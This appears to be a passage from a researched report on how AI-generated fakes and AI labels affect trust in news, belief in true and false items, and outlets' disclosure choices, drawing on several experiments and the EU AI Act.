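Fakes may also benefit reputable news organisations. If reliable information becomes scarce, a source that can vouch for what it publishes becomes more valuable, even if people trust it slightly less than before. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) presents this argument in a simple model. In the model, readers want accurate information, and demand for an outlet falls as its reports vary more widely around the truth. AI fakes increase this variation for every outlet, but a trustworthy outlet can prevent part of the increase.

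Some invented numbers show how trust and use can move in opposite directions. Suppose that a newspaper's variance is 1 and that of social media is 3, and that a reader weights each source by 1 divided by its variance. The newspaper's weight is then

(1 ÷ 1) ÷ (1 ÷ 1 + 1 ÷ 3) = 75%.

Now fakes add 1 to the variance of social media, but careful checking limits the newspaper's increase to 0.2. Its weight becomes

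(1 ÷ 1.2) ÷ (1 ÷ 1.2 + 1 ÷ 4) = 77%.

The reader now depends on the newspaper more, even though it is less reliable. If it had done no checking and its variance had also risen by 1, its weight would have fallen to 67%. With these numbers, its weight rises only if it keeps out more than two-thirds of the extra error.

Campante and colleagues tested the idea with readers of *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a leading German newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers, 94% of them subscribers, were randomly assigned one of two picture quizzes. One asked which image in each of three pairs was AI-generated, and the other asked in which countries the pictures were taken. Readers got 28% of the AI questions right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

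The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It also lowered trust in all six outlets and platforms on the questionnaire, by roughly 0.05 standard deviations each. On a scale with a maximum of 3, trust in the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by 0.02 from 2.91, while trust in Instagram and the tabloid *Bild* fell by about 0.05 from much lower levels. *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s lead over both therefore grew slightly, as the model predicts.

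Although trust fell, reading rose among the roughly 6,000 people whose visits the researchers could track. Those who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more over the next three days than those who had taken the other quiz. The increase came from people who already read the paper heavily, and after five days it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. After five months, about 2.9% of the AI-quiz group had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with 4.1% of the other group, a difference of fewer than 40 people. The amount readers said they would pay for news did not change.

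The AI quiz took four minutes and its effect on visits faded within a week, so it is not obvious how it could affect cancellations months later. Readers may have decided early on that the subscription was worth keeping, or chance may have made a small effect look larger. The AI quiz was also far harder than the comparison group's quiz, and that difficulty might have changed readers' behaviour. But readers in the comparison group who found their quiz hard visited no more often than those who found it easy.

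A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different sample of 1,683 people, found no effect on concern or trust. The sample was large enough to rule out a lasting rise in concern as big as the original one, but not a lasting fall of 0.05 standard deviations in trust in the other outlets and platforms. Nearly everyone gave *Süddeutsche Zeitung* the top mark for trust, which left little variation to measure.

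In Germany, a reminder of how convincing fakes are did make people trust real news less, as pessimists expect, but the fall was very small and there is no sign that it lasted. Readers did not give up on news, and the evidence on visits and cancellations favours the view that they value a trusted source more. The Canadian experiment supports the pessimists better, because people judged unfamiliar news items and could not rely on a newspaper they had chosen and paid for.

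The German findings may not apply to everyone, because almost all the participants already had an outlet they trusted nearly completely. People without one may respond to the same warning by believing nothing, and light readers in the German study did not visit more. The researchers have since completed a second trial, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), with about 100,000 people from a German news outlet's mailing list. It should estimate the effect on subscribers more precisely, but testing the argument on the wider public would require people who do not subscribe to anything.

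## What AI labels do to belief in true and false news

Publishers and platforms can label AI content that people cannot distinguish from human work. Labels change what people believe, but a label that makes people doubt a forged picture may also make them doubt an accurate article.

### Labels about origin and labels about harm

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two purposes of labelling. A process label, such as "AI-generated", describes how an item was made. A harm label, such as "False" or "Misleading", warns that the item may deceive people. A process label does not directly indicate whether an item is true, because a journalist can use AI to summarise an accurate report, and people can write false reports without AI.

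Suppose people rate true headlines at 60 out of 100 for believability and false ones at 35. Discernment, the gap between the two, is then 25. If an AI label on every headline lowers the ratings to 55 and 30, people become more sceptical but discernment stays at 25. If fact-checkers instead label only the false headlines "False", and belief in those drops to 20, discernment rises to 60 − 20 = 40.

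An AI label can also improve discernment if AI items are false more often than other items. Suppose the label still lowers belief in any headline by 5 points, but 80% of false headlines carry it and only 20% of true ones do. Average belief is then 60 − 0.2 × 5 = 59 for true headlines and 35 − 0.8 × 5 = 31 for false ones. Discernment rises from 25 to 28, although belief in each labeled true headline still falls by 5 points.

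Some evidence suggests that AI-generated news articles are more likely to contain errors. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) checked 100 articles that detection software had classed as AI-generated and 100 that it had classed as human-written. It found at least one made-up claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. AI origin is only a rough guide to accuracy, because an article with one invented quotation can be otherwise accurate and newer models may make fewer such errors.

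### Headlines, and what readers think the label means

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested AI labels on both true and false headlines. In their first experiment, run in 2023, each of 1,976 Americans saw 16 headlines formatted as Facebook posts with no outlet named. Half were true and half were false, and ChatGPT had written half of each kind. Some participants saw no labels. Other groups saw the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on all the AI headlines, on half of them, or on a mix of AI and human headlines. A final group saw false headlines labeled as false.

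Correct AI labels lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines by 0.21 points on a six-point scale. Without labels, people rated true headlines 1.32 points above false ones, and the AI label barely changed that gap because it affected both similarly. The "False" label lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines by 0.58 points and had no clear effect on true ones, widening the gap to about 1.9 points. Headlines by human journalists also lost credibility when wrongly given the AI label.

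The second experiment, with 3,003 Americans and Britons in March 2024, tested what readers take the label to mean. One group saw AI labels with no explanation. Three others first read a definition of "AI-generated":

- a journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style
- a journalist chose the topic and supplied sources, and AI wrote a first draft
- AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article.

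The label lowered ratings by 0.10 points, averaged over accuracy and willingness to share, when it came with no explanation. It lowered them about as much, by 0.08 points, with the third definition, and had no clear effect with either of the first two. Altay and Gilardi conclude that readers assume full automation unless told otherwise. When they asked participants directly what the label meant, the most widely accepted meaning was that AI had written the whole article.

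Both harmless definitions also mention a journalist, unlike the harmful one. Readers may have been responding to whether a person was responsible, rather than to how much of the work AI did. That would fit the surveys on the comfort gap, in which people accept AI help much more readily when a human is in charge.

### Full articles and persuasive messages

A headline gives readers little to judge except its label. In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon gave 1,483 Americans a full article to read, one of three generated by an AI company. The articles covered the film *Barbie*, a BRICS summit and the investigation of Hunter Biden, and the researchers attributed them to an invented outlet called "Intelligent Press". Half the participants saw a label at the top describing an autonomous system that worked "without any human prompting required", as quoted by Altay and Gilardi.

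The label lowered trust in the outlet from 5.9 to 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Ratings of the article's fairness barely changed, and its accuracy rating went from 2.06 to 2.03 on a four-point scale. With roughly 740 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.07 points, so the label could still have lowered accuracy ratings by as much, relative to the scale, as in Altay and Gilardi's second experiment. The evidence is clearer that readers can trust an outlet less for using AI without finding fault with the article itself.

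Trust fell most among people who trusted the news to begin with and those who knew most about how journalists work. Disappointing these readers would probably hurt a news organisation most. But the label had little effect on trust when the article ended with a list of the sources the AI had used. A source list lets readers check the work, and may also reassure those who never click on it.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* did find that a label made a full article seem less accurate. Its random sample of 3,861 British adults is the best of any experiment described here. Participants read an article about universal basic income laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, it ended with "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy,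 but not support for it. The effect on accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, which again suggests that part of the effect comes from not knowing what the label means.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) also found that AI labels had no significant effect on policy support. The researchers asked 1,601 Americans for their views on one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, before and after reading a message in its favour. GPT-4o wrote every message, but the researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The increase was 0.1 points larger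 with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +2.0). The AI label also had no significant effect on how accurate participants thought the message was or how willing they were to share it.

Nearly 95% of the AI-label group believed the label, so inattention cannot explain the result. The word "expert" in the label might explain it, because it endorsed the AI. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the messages and filled the messages with evidence, which readers can assess regardless of who wrote it. Some earlier studies did find a penalty. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the field, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI rather than by a human. Gallegos and colleagues instead measured the change in people's views, which can differ from how persuasive people judge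 an argument to be.

### Images

People can learn more about whether news is true from an AI label on a picture than from one on an article. An article makes the same claims whether a person or AI wrote it, but a photograph is evidence that something happened, and readers lose that evidence when they learn that AI made the picture.

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI image that fact-checkers or journalists had identified as misleading. In the first experiment, a label stating that the post contained "media that was generated using artificial intelligence" lowered belief in its claim by 0.14 standard deviations. A "Manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27 and a "False" label by 0.23, though the difference between the "False" label and the AI label could be due to chance. In the second experiment,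 a label stating that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief the most, by 0.34 standard deviations.

The plain AI label had no clear effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post, so platforms that want to slow the spread of fakes would need something stronger. Since every post was misleading, the experiments cannot show how the same label affects a true post with an AI illustration. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* warns that people who see such a post may confuse the authenticity of the picture with the truth of the information beside it.

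The table shows the effect of AI labels alone on belief or perceived accuracy. Percentages are shares of the full range of each rating scale. The last row describes a German experiment on images, which is discussed below.

| Experiment | Labelled item | Items not chosen as false | False or misleading items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi, first experiment | Headline, no outlet | about 4% lower | about 4% lower |
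| *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* | Article in BBC style | 4% lower | not tested |
| Toff and Simon | Article, invented outlet | no clear change | not tested |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy message, no outlet | no clear change | not tested |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, first experiment | Post with AI image | not tested | 0.14 standard deviations lower |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Post with AI image | not tested | 9% lower |

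Only Altay and Gilardi labelled both true and false items, so the direct evidence that AI labels leave discernment unchanged comes from one team and is limited to headlines. The other experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to show why their effects vary. Context also matters. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of reader reviews, cites research in which people trusted AI-written text less when they believed that only some of the content came from AI, as in most news feeds.

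Most of these experiments also used an unknown outlet or none. *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes a more realistic trial that the journalism project Trusting News ran with Toff and 10 newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. People saw disclosures in real news stories, and many people's general unease about AI influenced how they judged journalists' use of it. A familiar outlet does not seem to remove the problem, though it may reduce it.

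### What labels do to unlabelled items

Platforms fail to label much of the AI content they have promised to label. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and found that even the best platform labelled them inconsistently. If users come to expect labels on AI content, they may mistake an unlabelled fake for a real photograph.

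Pennycook and colleagues found a similar problem with fact-checking in 2020 and called it the implied truth effect. Putting warnings on some false headlines slightly increased people's belief in the false headlines that had no warning. In their first experiment, this increase was about a third as large as the drop in belief in the headlines with warnings.

Studies have found mixed evidence on whether AI labels make people believe unlabelled content more. Altay and Gilardi found no significant change in ratings of unlabelled headlines in either of their experiments. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan found a significant increase in belief in unlabelled images in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with genuine news photographs and six with misleading AI images. Two groups saw three of the AI images labelled, one with "AI-generated" and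 the other with "Misleading". Both labels lowered belief that the pictured event had happened by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Belief in the unlabelled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A rise of 0.019 on that scale equals about 0.1 points on Altay and Gilardi's six-point scale, and their second experiment could not rule out a rise of up to 0.11. In that experiment, they also told all participants, including the group that saw no labels, that any AI headlines would be labelled. That group therefore already had a reason to think its headlines were written by people, which would have hidden some of the effect.

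The implied truth effect is harmful only if it raises belief in fakes. In the German experiment, labels raised belief in genuine photographs by 0.024 and in unlabelled AI images by 0.011, and the second figure could be chance. Taking the labelled and unlabelled AI images together, average belief in them changed by

(−0.091 + 0.011) ÷ 2 = −0.040.

Discernment therefore rose by roughly 0.064 (0.024 + 0.040). Partial labelling helped on balance because every labelled image was misleading and every genuine photograph showed a real event. If only one in 10 of the fakes had been labelled, and the effects on the rest had been the same, average belief in fakes would have barely changed.

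Outside experiments, many people rarely notice AI labels. The Reuters Institute's 2025 survey found that 19% of people saw AI labels on news daily and 28% weekly, while 77% used news daily. In 2026, according to Simon, 24% had seen a label in the past week. These figures do not show whether exposure to labels rose or fell, because the 2025 survey asked how often people see labels, while the 2026 figure counts anyone who saw at least one in a single week. The 2026 average also covers nine countries instead of six.

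### The disclosure dilemma

More than 80% of participants in Toff and Simon's experiment said that news organisations should alert their audience when they use AI (81% of those who had seen no label and 84% of those who had). Yet the label lowered trust in the outlet. Toff and Simon call this the "dilemma of AI disclosure". An outlet that discloses its use of AI loses trust that a competitor can keep by not disclosing, so each has a reason not to disclose.

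One answer is that outlets should disclose anyway, because readers are entitled to the information and trust that depends on withholding it is not worth much. The loss of trust also looks modest, at 0.4 points out of 10 for an outlet that nobody had heard of, and exposure to AI labels did not lower trust in news generally in either of Altay and Gilardi's experiments. Not disclosing is also risky, as about 15% of people in the 2025 Reuters survey said they often or always suspected unlabelled AI use. Toff and Simon compared disclosed AI use with undisclosed use that readers never discovered. An experiment in which some readers later learned of undisclosed AI use would show whether discovery reduces trust more than disclosure does, as seems likely.

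Altay and Gilardi favour narrower labels. They argue that platforms should mark false items as false whether a human or AI made them, and that the benefit of putting AI labels on harmless items is debatable. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels* similarly argues that labels should reflect whether a change matters to the audience, not just that someone used AI. But somebody has to establish what is false or what matters, which takes time, whereas software can attach an AI label as soon as it detects a marker in the file. Narrower labels will therefore reach fewer items, though they can be more effective on the items they reach.

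For news organisations, the more practical course is to explain what the AI did. Among the participants in Toff and Simon's experiment who wanted disclosure, 78% asked for a note describing how journalists had used AI. Such a note could correct the assumption that AI did all the work, and a list of sources could limit the remaining damage. The extra detail may not deter readers. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found that more detailed labels on AI images seemed more transparent to users and did not change how much they engaged with the posts.

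Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, anyone who publishes text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose if AI generated or manipulated it. Text is exempt if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that the Act's labelling duties are scheduled to start in August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue.

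With that exception, legally required labels on text should appear mainly where no editor has checked the work, which is close to what readers already assume an AI label means. But a newspaper can publish an article that began as an AI draft without a label if an editor reviewed it and the paper takes responsibility for it, so readers who treat a missing label as proof of human authorship will sometimes be wrong.
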